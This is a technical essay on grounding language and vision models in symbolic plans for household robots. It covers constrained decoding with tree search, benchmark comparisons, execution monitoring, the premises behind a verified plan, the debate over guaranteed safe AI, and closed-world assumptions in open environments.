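
p′(v) = p(v) / (the sum of p over all permitted tokens) if v is permitted, and 0 otherwise.

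When an action is complete, the program applies its effects and works out the permitted actions for the next state. In the apple kitchen, leaving out the pointless goto from a place to itself, the permitted actions are:

| State | Permitted next actions | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| at(table), inside(apple, fridge), hand-free | goto(table, fridge) | goto(table, fridge) |
| at(fridge), inside(apple, fridge), hand-free | goto(fridge, table), open(fridge) | open(fridge) |
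| at(fridge), inside(apple, fridge), hand-free, is-open(fridge) | goto(fridge, table), open(fridge), pick(apple, fridge) | pick(apple, fridge) |
| at(fridge), is-open(fridge), holding(apple) | goto(fridge, table) | goto(fridge, table) |
| at(table), is-open(fridge), holding(apple) | goto(table, fridge), place(apple, table) | place(apple, table) |

(The robot may open a fridge that is already open because the kitchen's action model doesn't require it to be shut.)

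In the second row, the robot stands in front of the shut fridge. Suppose the model gives "pick" a probability of 0.7, "goto" 0.2 and "open" 0.1, and each word is one token. The restriction lowers "pick" to zero and raises the other two to 2/3 and 1/3.

Every complete plan written this way is executable under the action model. The proof is by induction on the number of actions:

1. Before the first action, the plan is empty and the state is the one that exploration produced. Nothing has been violated yet.
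2. Suppose that the first i actions are executable and lead to state sᵢ. The model writes the next action token by token, and after each token the text is still the beginning of some action in A(sᵢ). The action can end only when the text is the full name of one of them. Its preconditions therefore hold in sᵢ.
3. The program applies the action's effects to get the next state, sᵢ₊₁, and the same argument covers the action after that.

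The guarantee holds in the simulator only if the action model is sound and exploration has bound the names to the right objects. If exploration wrongly recorded the fridge as open, the mask would permit pick(apple, fridge) as soon as the robot reached the fridge, and the proof would still be valid.

The opposite mistake, missing an object that is there, causes harm that is easier to overlook. If exploration missed the apple, the mask would give pick(apple, fridge) probability zero in every state, even if the language model assigned a high probability to an apple being in the fridge. A direct planner can act on a good guess about something it hasn't seen, but the mask prevents that here.

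### Searching for the goal

The proof does not involve the goal. At the shut fridge, "goto" now has a probability of 2/3, so a model that always takes the most likely token walks back to the table. From there the only permitted action is to return to the fridge. If the model gives the same probabilities again, the robot walks back and forth forever, even though every step is executable.

Albinhassan and colleagues therefore combine the mask with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out many continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. At each point it follows the permitted token with the highest score:

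score(v) = Q(v) + c · p′(v) · √N / (1 + N(v)).

Here Q(v) is the estimated value of continuing with v, based on the plans the search has already tried. N counts the visits to this point in the tree, N(v) counts how often the search chose v there, and c sets how much the search explores. If all of the first eight visits went to "goto", the second term is about 0.21c for "goto" and 0.94c for "open". Unless "goto" has led to much better plans, the search tries "open" next.

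A plan that reaches the goal gets a fixed reward. Any other plan gets −h − λ × (its length), where h estimates how far its last state is from the goal. If h is the number of actions still needed and λ = 0.1, going to the fridge and opening it scores −3 − 0.2 = −3.2, while going to the fridge and back scores −5.2. The search can therefore rank opening the fridge higher before it has found a complete solution.

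If the search tree is finite and contains a solution, the probability of trying that solution approaches one as the number of simulations grows. The experiments limited the search to 250 seconds per task, so this convergence does not guarantee that it would find a solution in time.

The estimates of h come from standard planning heuristics, including some in Fast Downward. That planner could presumably have searched for a plan itself using the same facts, goal and action model, as in LLM+P, but Albinhassan and colleagues don't report a comparison with this approach. Their experiments therefore don't show what the language model adds to the planning phase.

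### Results in two simulated homes

VirtualHome has 200 tasks, such as putting a wineglass in the dishwasher. ALFWorld has 134, for which the agent gets pictures instead of the text descriptions used to test NSI. The agent ran on open Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the comparison, a "direct" model chose the next action itself from each new picture.

| Success rate | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
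|---|---|---|
| Full agent, 4B | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Full agent, 9B | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Full agent, 27B | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Direct, 4B | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Direct, 27B | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |

The smallest full agent beat the largest direct Qwen model by 32 percentage points in VirtualHome and 63 in ALFWorld. The full agents typically used four to six pictures per task, compared with 13 to 34 for the direct models. Gemini 3 Flash was much stronger than the direct Qwen models, and its performance in VirtualHome did not differ statistically significantly from the 4B agent's.

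Albinhassan and colleagues then tested the parts of the planning phase separately, always starting from the facts that the 27B model had collected:

| 27B model | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mask nor search | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Neither, with long written reasoning | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Mask only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Both | 99.0% | 95.5% |

(The ALFWorld percentages in the first four rows fit 130 tasks but not 134, so a few tasks may be missing from those tests. That can't explain a gap of 63 points.)

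In VirtualHome, where successful plans had at most eight actions, either the mask or the search was enough on its own. The agent needed both in ALFWorld, where plans had up to 30 actions. With only the mask, the model wrote executable plans, but most of them did not reach the goal.

Like LLM-Modulo, the "search only" version can write impossible actions but stops as soon as the action model confirms that a candidate plan is valid and reaches the goal. Within the time limit, it found far fewer such plans than the version that never wrote an impossible action. Unlike LLM-Modulo, it gave the model no feedback on what was wrong with each rejected plan.

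Most of the remaining failures happened during exploration. Averaged over the three model sizes, the agent failed to get an adequate description of the scene in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. In a further 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks, all with the 4B model, it had a usable description but didn't reach the goal. Typical problems were a fork that blended into a tabletop, or a long search that ended before the agent had looked in the right container. The direct models failed in other ways. In ALFWorld, the 27B direct model got stuck repeating one action or alternating between two in 42.5% of tasks.

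The agent relies on an action model and an exploration controller written by people. A fixed program also produces the logical goal from the benchmark's symbolic annotation, so the agent never has to interpret a sentence like "put the wineglass in the dishwasher". In LLM+P, by contrast, GPT-4 has to write the goal itself. The agent also carries out its finished plan without checking the scene again, which suits a simulator where nothing changes unexpectedly.

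### Why grounding worked here and failed in ViPlan

Grounding was the weak point in ViPlan's household tasks, yet here a model with 4 billion parameters collected enough facts for more than nine tasks in ten. The two systems collect facts in very different ways:

| | ViPlan's grounder | Albinhassan and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a relation | One answer about the current picture | Several viewpoints or a successful interaction |
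| Facts it needs | Every predicate for the objects in view, including nextto and reachable | Where the goal objects are and the state of relevant containers |
| Hidden objects | The simulator supplies the facts | The agent opens containers and looks |
| After a failed action | The VLM answers the same questions again | The failure goes into the record, and the controller can require another inspection |
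| While carrying out the plan | More questions before and after each action | No questions |

The choice of facts used to describe the state may matter most. ViPlan's household plans all depended on the VLM's unreliable answers about `reachable`. In the VirtualHome prompt that Albinhassan and colleagues print, the starting state has six facts: three objects or places are visible, the wineglass is on the kitchen table, the dishwasher is closed, and the hand is empty. The action "walk" determines whether the robot is close enough to the wineglass, so the VLM never has to judge this from a picture.

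When the agent successfully picks up an object to test a relation, the confirmation comes from the simulator, not the VLM. ViPlan's grounder, by contrast, relied on the VLM's answers even after the simulator had rejected an action.

Nobody has tested how much each of these differences contributes. Albinhassan and colleagues varied only the planning phase, so they did not test an agent that accepts a relation after one look, or one that has to establish every predicate. They also did not run their agent on ViPlan's tasks, which use a different simulator and different models.

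The evidence is partial. The direct Qwen models received the same success and failure messages from the simulator and still did badly, so feedback alone isn't enough. RoVLaP's gains on ViPlan's household tasks suggest that collecting evidence from several views helps, though RoVLaP also changed the planning.

Direct planning did comparatively well in ViPlan but badly in Albinhassan and colleagues' study. This may be partly because their direct models had to find objects that were out of view, while ViPlan gave its direct planner information about them.

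### Can strong models plan without symbolic help?

Albinhassan and colleagues' main comparison uses fairly small models, and larger ones have become much better planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new PDDL tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Some were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each language model had one attempt per task without tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. VAL checked the language models' plans. The researchers also tested a version of the tasks with all names replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

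| Tasks solved out of 360 | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the winners of the 2023 competition, so it is no longer true that the best LLMs can't plan. Its results varied by domain. It solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners, compared with 30 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of the 45 about planetary rovers, compared with 31. When the names in the tasks were replaced with random ones, Gemini often still recognised a familiar domain, such as Sokoban, from its structure. In the four domains it didn't recognise, the random names reduced the number of tasks it solved by only seven in total, so memory of known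 puzzles can't account for most of its success.

Newer models do better on a narrower test. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) gave seven models 320 puzzles on a 4 × 4 board, three times each, with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves. The models had to write the whole solution at once, without tools. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each succeeded in all 960 trials. They also succeeded in every trial on a separate set of puzzles with shortest solutions of 50 and 60 moves, but these solutions averaged 71 to 99 moves more than necessary.

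The weaker models mostly failed in a way that a mask wouldn't fix. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 422 of its 960 trials. Only 33 of those failures contained an illegal move; in the other 389, every move was legal but the puzzle wasn't solved. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar divide in open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning were better at judging which actions are possible, but hardly better at judging which states can be reached. This may partly explain why the mask had to be combined with a search in ALFWorld.

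Models seem to plan less well when they also have to keep track of the situation. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) described 50 tasks in English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan first. When agents acted step by step, and one impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. The step-by-step agents could have looked up the task, written a complete plan and then carried it out, so the lower score isn't due to a harder problem. They mostly acted without looking up the current state, and most of their failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold.

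Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. A classical planner that has explored every reachable state can prove that no plan exists under its planning model. At least one of the four models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is old, so current models would probably do better.

The comparison has also shifted for LLM+P-style systems. *PDDLCoder* (2026) presents a language-model agent that writes PDDL for a planner. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the agent outperformed models that wrote plans directly, but every other PDDL-writing system tested did worse than those models. This ranking didn't always hold with other language models.

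Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, still argue against using a language model to solve each task afresh. They propose using it once, to write a planner for a whole family of problems. The model could write a PDDL domain, the code for a search, or a program that solves every task of that kind. People can then test and maintain the result, and run it with little computation and without the model. The strongest model they discuss is GPT-5, which they describe as approaching LAMA, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's results weaken their argument about accuracy. Their argument about computation still holds, because Corrêa and colleagues' classical planners ran on one processor core and typically took seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

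### Planning well and being checkable

A model can be an excellent planner and still give the user no way to tell its good plans from its bad ones. VAL accepted Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans in 245 of 360 tasks, and the model didn't produce a valid plan in the other 115. A user with only the model's output would have to find the mistakes in plans that can run to hundreds of steps. Even 960 successes in 960 independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Replaying a particular plan shows whether it works under the rules.

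VAL can test a plan from Gemini as easily as one from Scorpion Maidu, given an action model and a starting state. As models improve, the mask becomes less useful, because a strong model writes few impossible actions and can try again when a checker finds one. The checker stays useful as long as the model makes any mistakes that matter.

A model that controls a robot directly may leave nothing for such a checker to read. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6-Astra on 12 robotics benchmarks, where it outperformed earlier systems by wide margins when it could study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. But it often had trouble confirming that an action had physically succeeded and identifying which task condition was still unmet. In a prototype household test, it also lost track of changes it had caused, such as leaving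 a refrigerator open. The five-step apple plan leaves the fridge open too, but its final state includes is-open(fridge), which a program can compare with a rule that the door must be shut.

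## What a checked plan guarantees, premise by premise

A validator can prove that the five-step apple plan is valid and ends with the apple on the table. To conclude that the robot will do what its owner wants, we need five more premises:

1. The facts that the plan relies on are true when the robot starts.
2. The action model is sound: when a skill runs as intended, it changes the facts exactly as the model lists.
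3. Each skill (the motor program behind an action) does what the model says on this occasion.
4. Nothing else changes those facts in the meantime.
5. The goal and the safety rules say what people want.

The proof of validity establishes none of these premises. Shakey's builders already knew that their guarantee was conditional. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) wrote that the remaining steps of a plan can run and will complete the task if the facts they need are true in the robot's surroundings and the actions have their described effects. This doesn't guarantee that the task is the right one, because the task is whatever formula someone typed in.

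### The facts are true

An owner asks for tea with sugar, but the jar marked "sugar" contains salt. The VLM reads the label correctly, and the robot finds the jar and adds one level spoonful. The tea is undrinkable, and the only error is the fact contains(jar, sugar).

VLMs often get at least one fact wrong in a household scene, but a plan doesn't need every fact. The apple plan relies on three facts at the start, and would rely on the same three in a kitchen with hundreds of possible facts. An agent can concentrate on checking those few, as Albinhassan and colleagues' agent did when it tested relations by picking things up.

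This helps much less with safety rules. Fetching the apple depends on a few facts about the apple and the fridge, but a rule against running the microwave with metal inside depends on everything in the microwave, including a spoon the robot overlooked. Some facts are also hard to test this way. Picking up the jar and putting it back confirms where the jar is, but the robot would have to taste the contents to confirm what they are.

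### The action model is sound

Suppose the robot has to put both a bowl and an apple on the table, and the apple is in the bowl in the fridge. In the kitchen's action model, pick(bowl, fridge) removes only the bowl from the fridge, so a plan to fetch the bowl and then go back for the apple is valid. But carrying the bowl to the table also moves the apple, so the apple is no longer in the fridge when the robot returns for it.

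A conditional effect, like the one for the briefcase in the PDDL manual, would fix this model. But the model will always omit something else, such as a sticky shelf or a bowl that is holding up the milk. AI researchers call this the qualification problem, because no list of conditions for an everyday action ever seems to be complete.

A model can be safe without being complete if it is cautious enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) requires a model to cover the possible effects that matter to the safety rules and, where feasible, to include too many rather than too few. For the fridge, the model could specify that picking up an object may move anything that touches it. The robot would then have to look again before relying on the apple's position. But caution can leave the planner with no plan, as happens if the model specifies that the fridge door may swing shut after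 every opening. The model can also miss effects that nobody thought of, although trial and error, as in SkillWrapper, can reveal some of them.

### Each skill does what the model says

The simplest failure here is a wet apple slipping out of the gripper. The model correctly describes what a successful pick does, but this pick failed.

A skill can also fail because no suitable movement exists. If a milk carton stands in front of the apple, the arm may have no path to it, even though all the symbolic preconditions of pick(apple, fridge) hold. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) studies planning in which the planner first ignores the less important preconditions to get an abstract plan, and then fills in the details. A hierarchy of levels has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, every abstract plan can be refined into a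 detailed one. This property would rule out the failure above, and the planner would never have to go back and choose a different abstract plan.

If we treat the symbolic plan as the abstract level and the arm's movements as the detailed one, the kitchen lacks this property. Moving the milk first solves the problem. But the five-step plan is also valid, so a checker that uses only the symbols accepts both plans, even though no movement of the arm can carry out the five-step one.

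Bacchus and Yang gave conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check quickly. But in a follow-up, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, they called the property a strong requirement that hierarchies don't often meet in practice. They therefore modelled how much a planner has to search when each abstract plan has only some probability of being refined into a detailed plan.

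One remedy is to add a precondition to pick, such as reachable(x), that holds only when the arm has a path. Konidaris and colleagues do something similar when they derive symbols from the states in which a skill can run. However, the robot then has to determine whether reachable(apple) is true, which GPT-5.2 did badly in ViPlan's household tasks. The new precondition therefore makes the third premise more likely to hold but the first less likely. A motion planner, which computes a path for the arm from the shapes of the objects, can check reachability without a VLM, but the shapes still come from a camera. The pick can also fail when a path exists, for example if the apple is wet and slips.

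### Nothing else changes the facts

While the robot crosses the room, a child takes the apple out of the fridge and eats it. All the starting facts were true, and the robot will drive and open the door as the model predicts.

In a home with people in it, something like this will happen all the time, so it would be unreasonable to assume that it doesn't. The usual answer is *execution monitoring*, which Shakey already did after each step. Its monitor, PLANEX, first works out which facts the rest of the plan needs at each point. It starts from the goal and goes backwards. At each action, it crosses out the facts that the action will add and writes in the action's preconditions. For the apple plan, this gives:

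| Next action | Facts that the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| goto(table, fridge) | at(table), inside(apple, fridge), hand-free |
| open(fridge) | at(fridge), inside(apple, fridge), hand-free |
| pick(apple, fridge) | at(fridge), is-open(fridge), inside(apple, fridge), hand-free |
| goto(fridge, table) | at(fridge), holding(apple) |
| place(apple, table) | at(table), holding(apple) |
| none | on(apple, table) |

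Before each step, the monitor searches for the lowest row whose facts are all true and carries out that row's action. If the door swings shut before the robot can pick up the apple, only the second row is true, so the robot opens the door again. If somebody has already put the apple on the table, the last row is true and the robot stops. If the child has eaten the apple, no row is true, and the monitor runs STRIPS again to make a new plan.

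Fikes traced a longer example on paper. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its stored model has one box in the wrong place, lacks another box and lists a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, takes a picture and adds the box to the model. It then drives to the misplaced box's stored location, finds nothing there and takes another picture. The picture shows that the box is already next to its neighbour, so the monitor skips pushing it there. At the closed door, the monitor calls for a new plan, which goes through two other doors.

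Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, made the monitor more flexible by replacing particular objects in a stored plan with variables. In their imaginary example, a robot wants to push a box under a window and climb on it, but finds a different box already there. The monitor binds the variable to that box and continues. They noted that making a new plan after every step would remove many of these problems but take too much computation.

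All of this depends on the robot's stored model of the room. PLANEX tests its rows against that model, so if the model still lists inside(apple, fridge) when the fridge is empty, the robot keeps heading for the fridge. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) sets this problem aside by assuming that new information reaches the monitor already expressed as predicates.

VLMs can now supply those predicates. *DKPROMPT* (Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to check the preconditions before each action and the effects after it, much as ViPlan's grounder does. When a check gives an unexpected answer, DKPROMPT corrects only the facts it has just checked and then makes a new plan, whereas ViPlan's system queries the whole state again. The VLM can also answer "skip", which leaves a fact as it was.

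They tested this on five household tasks in a simulator where actions often fail: the robot drops things, or a door stays shut. Averaged over the five tasks, the success rates were:

| What the VLM checks | Success |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects | 66.5% |
| Effects only | 53.0% |
| Preconditions only | 40.5% |

(The paper reports 41.5% for the last row, but its five task results average 40.5%.) The full system also did better than one that asked general questions, such as whether the robot's action had succeeded. The preconditions and effects apparently focus a VLM on the relevant details. A planner that checked nothing did worse than every system that asked questions.

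The monitor still misses some failures because it checks only predicates that a camera can show. The simulator gives the robot the true values of a few others, such as whether its hand is empty. The system assumes that the rest are true, including the ones for whether an appliance is on or a cup is full. The monitor therefore can't detect when the simulator makes the robot fail to switch on an appliance or fill a cup completely. Zhang and colleagues also assume that only the robot's own actions cause surprises and leave interference by people to future work, so their tests don't show how the system would cope with the child and the apple.

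A bigger difficulty is that the monitor uses the same perception that produced the starting facts. Suppose a grip slips in 10% of attempts and the VLM notices four slips out of five. Monitoring then cuts undetected slips from 10% of attempts to 2%. If the VLM also reports a slip after 5% of good grips, 4.5% of attempts lead to unnecessary replanning. That would still be a useful improvement, but a drinking glass is both slippery and hard to see, so the VLM may miss slips most often on the objects that slip most. A force sensor in the gripper would be a better way to check whether the grip held, because glare and clear glass don't affect it.

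### The goal and the rules say what people want

A user tells the robot to clear the table, and a language model translates this into ∀y ¬on(y, table), "nothing is on the table". The nearest container is the rubbish bin, so the robot puts the plates, a newspaper and the user's passport in it. Every fact is correct and every action and skill works as planned, but the goal doesn't specify where the objects should go.

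Adding rules helps with the cases that people foresee. In the comments on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), one reader accepts that we can prove things about a program's own behaviour, such as that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but argues that harm to the rest of the world is a different kind of problem. To prove that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet, we would first have to list every way the program's actions could harm something else. We could forbid the program to affect anything, but then it would be useless.

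The most practical reply is to restrict what the agent may do instead of listing everything that could go wrong. For instance, the robot could be free to put things in the dishwasher but need permission to use the bin. A person can also review the predicted final state before the robot acts. The checker has already computed that state, and inside(passport, bin) would stand out in it. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes tools that would help people put their goals into words and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also suggests rules that compare the risk of harm from the agent's actions with the risk if it did nothing.

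These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. A user shown forty facts about where things will end up may not read them all, and the list can include only facts for which the system has predicates. Flatmates may also disagree about what belongs in the bin, and Ammann treats whose preferences a specification should reflect as an open question.

### A bound on the probability of failure

If all five premises hold, a valid plan succeeds, so it can fail only if at least one premise fails. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. With F₁ to F₅ for the failures of the five premises, this gives

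P(success) ≥ 1 − [P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃) + P(F₄) + P(F₅)].

If each of the five premises fails 2% of the time, the plan succeeds at least 90% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. The probability that all five premises hold is 0.98⁵ ≈ 90.4% if the failures are independent and 98% if they always happen together.

A 2% failure rate is hard to meet because each probability covers the whole plan. The apple plan uses five skills, so each skill may fail only about 0.4% of the time. Perception can also fail much more often than 2%. In Azran and Keren's household scenes, even the set of likely states missed the true state 14% of the time. If the facts fail at that rate and the other four premises stay at 2%, the guarantee drops to 78%. If each of the five premises fails 20% of the time, the guarantee drops to zero.

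To show with 95% confidence that a premise fails at most 2% of the time, we need 149 independent trials without a failure. For 95% confidence in all five figures together, we need 228 such trials for each premise. Testing the finished robot on the apple task would be much easier, since 29 successes in a row are enough to show a success rate of at least 90%. Testing each premise separately is worthwhile only when the same parts are used in many different tasks.

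These counts also apply only if future tasks resemble the tests. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity's AI agent that never leaks donor information in 10,000 tests. This shows that nobody observed a leak, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent won't leak anything in use, and it doesn't show that the agent can't. Statistically, 10,000 clean trials put the failure rate below about 0.03%, but only for cases drawn from the same source. A robot that passed its tests in well-lit kitchens with white fridges may do much worse in a dark kitchen with a glass-door fridge, and we can't work out how much worse from the test results.

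Planning makes measurement harder still, because a planner favors short plans, and a false fact such as is-open(fridge) makes a plan shorter. The facts behind the chosen plans may therefore be wrong more often than the average fact. We would have to measure error rates on the facts used in those plans, and repeat this when the goals or the action model change.

The fifth premise is the hardest to measure. Researchers can label images to measure how often a VLM is wrong about a door, but they have no comparable set of labelled household goals, and people often don't know what they meant until they see the result.

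### Finding and repairing faults

A symbolic check also catches mistakes by whatever wrote the plan, so the bound doesn't include them. Without a checker, they would add a sixth term to the sum, and it could be large, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nearly a third of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks. When the checker rejects a plan, the system declines the task or tries again.

When a checked plan fails, the record helps an engineer find the cause. After the salty tea, the engineer can see contains(jar, sugar) in the list of starting facts and know to look for the fault in perception. With the bowl, the starting facts were right and each skill worked, so the fault must be in the action model, and the engineer can fix it by adding one effect to the pick action. Neither repair requires retraining the other parts. Yang and colleagues traced the planning failures of their Franka arm to two predicates,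 and moving the camera closer seemed to fix the problem. A network that turns images directly into movements has no such list to inspect, and retraining it to fix one mistake may change its behaviour elsewhere.

Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that trust in an agent depends partly on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, not just on how it behaves. A person can at least examine a plan and its supporting facts to assess this use of knowledge. People can also examine the rules before the robot acts, when a bad rule is easiest to correct.

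The remaining risk is largely in perception and specification, so a sceptic could object that none of this solves the problem and only moves it there. Ammann makes the same observation in favour of verification, arguing that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so those are what people need to check carefully.

Whether converting a scene into symbols helps depends on how hard the resulting perceptual questions are. "Is the apple in the fridge?" is easier to answer than "What should the robot do for the next thirty steps?", and Albinhassan and colleagues' agent, which relied on questions of the first kind, did far better than direct planning. But direct planning did much better in ViPlan's household tasks, where the symbolic system also had to judge what was reachable. In those tasks, the conversion made the problem harder.

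### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The same argument is going on about AI systems in general. Dalrymple and colleagues want these systems to have a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of breaking a safety rule. The guarantee has three components. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* says which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the kitchen, these correspond roughly to the action model with its starting facts, the goal and safety rules, and the plan checker. The guarantee is therefore as conditional as the one for the apple plan.

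Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would lack accurate enough data about the initial conditions to derive strong guarantees. For the apple plan, these objections cast doubt on both the action model and the starting facts.

Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physicists do have a complete formal account of everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have well-tested models built on it. He also argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because we can design new ones so that proofs about them are possible. Another commenter doubted that fundamental physics alone is enough to make everyday predictions, arguing that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not work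 out how water freezes under pressure without experiments.

For a household robot, Dickson's argument is more convincing. Even a complete theory of physics wouldn't let the robot work out whether there is an apple behind the milk. Omohundro's point about design is stronger, because a builder can choose a fridge that reports whether its door is open, but the builder can't redesign everything in someone's home.

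The two sides are closer on software. Omohundro aims to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware against attacks by AI. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that modelling the effects of DNA is far beyond present science. It welcomes AI-written tools with proofs of correctness, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Another FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*, calls for the law to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as it bans drugs that lack them. Its supporting example is a neural network that learned to add numbers. Researchers extracted the network's method as a Python program and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The talk calls this a toy example, and the task also has an exact specification and no outside world to model.

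The main attempt to put these ideas into practice has also moved towards software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple originally directed, with £59 million. The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to pay a special team to develop AI for the programme. Ammann, who now directs it, reports that £18 million went to mathematical tools instead, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

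The programme now starts with cybersecurity. One precedent is an American military project in which verified software components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. The shift to cybersecurity fits the critics' view that proofs work best where the model closely matches the system, but ARIA gives different reasons, mainly that results come faster in information technology and that time is short. Ammann still lists medical devices, power grids and robots working among people as possible later applications.

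The critics' question about the model will also come up in safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives criteria for evidence from formal verification, including how well the verified model corresponds to the real system and whether a reader can trace the assumptions. A safety case for the apple robot would therefore need both the proof and evidence about the robot's camera, gripper and kitchen.

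## Planning where objects, relations and events are not known in advance

The engineers who write a safety case for the apple robot can cover only the objects and events they thought of, and a real home or website always has others. An environment is *open* if the agent's objects, predicates and action model leave out something that matters. This can happen in five ways:

| What is missing | Example | What the agent's facts contain |
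|---|---|---|
| An object is present but out of view | Someone stores a plastic chopping board in the oven, and the robot is about to preheat it | Nothing is inside the oven |
| An object's kind has no symbol | A guest has put an insulin pen in the fridge, and the closest type in the robot's list is "marker" | A marker is in the fridge, so tidying up means moving it to the desk |
| A relation has no predicate | A wine glass stands just behind the apple | The apple and the glass are both in the fridge |
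| Events happen without the agent | A flight gets more expensive while a web agent compares hotels | The flight costs what it did ten minutes ago |
| Someone has arranged the observations to mislead | A shop's page says "free sample" above a button that starts a paid subscription | The order costs nothing |

### How "not seen" becomes "not there"

Suppose the owner of an oven has set a rule that the robot must never switch it on with something inside. As a precondition, this is ¬∃x inside(x, oven). There is a chopping board in the oven, but the robot has never opened the door, so its state contains no fact of the form inside(x, oven). Under the closed-world assumption, all such facts are false, so the precondition holds and the checker approves a plan that will melt the board.

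The closed-world assumption treats any fact missing from the robot's model as false. The harm this causes depends on whether a plan needs something to be present or absent. If a plan needs inside(apple, fridge) and that fact is missing, the robot does nothing, which is inconvenient but safe. If a plan needs the oven to be empty and the model is missing an object inside it, the robot goes ahead anyway. Safety rules mostly require that something is absent, so the assumption fails where mistakes are most harmful.

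A partial repair, which Zhao and colleagues' planner already used, is to let a fact be *unknown*. The negation of an unknown fact is unknown too, and "A and B" is unknown unless one of them is false or both are true. If the robot may act only when a precondition is true, an unknown blocks the action until the robot finds out more. (Azran and colleagues do something similar with probabilities, giving a hidden fact a belief of one half.)

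The robot can only record facts about objects it has names for. It can mark inside(pan-1, oven) as unknown for a pan it has seen before, but it has no name for a chopping board it has never seen. If that board is in the oven, the robot could establish every fact about every object on its list and still melt the board by turning the oven on.

For this it needs a *local closed-world statement*, such as "every object inside the oven is on my list". With that statement, anything not listed as inside the oven really is somewhere else, while the rest of the kitchen stays open. A *sensing action*, which the robot takes to find something out, can establish the statement. Here the robot would open the oven and look:

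| What the robot has seen | Closed-world assumption | Unknowns with a local statement |
|---|---|---|
| A shut oven | empty | unknown |
| An open oven with a board in it | not empty | not empty |
| An open oven, every corner visible, nothing in it | empty | empty |
| An open oven, nothing visible, the back in darkness | empty | unknown |

The last row is the hardest in practice, because a program has to decide whether the camera saw enough. The robot must also withdraw the statement once someone else could have used the oven. Opening every cupboard to establish such a statement would take too long, so the planner should request only the statements that the plan relies on.

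### Guessing first and checking later

A robot can make up a name for an object it needs but hasn't seen. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HUME, a system in which a language model writes hypotheses such as "there may be a plate in fridge 2". The system then adds a provisional object, plate*, and the condition that the robot must be at that fridge with the door open to check the guess. Other hypotheses concern an object's properties or what an action does, such as which light a switch controls.

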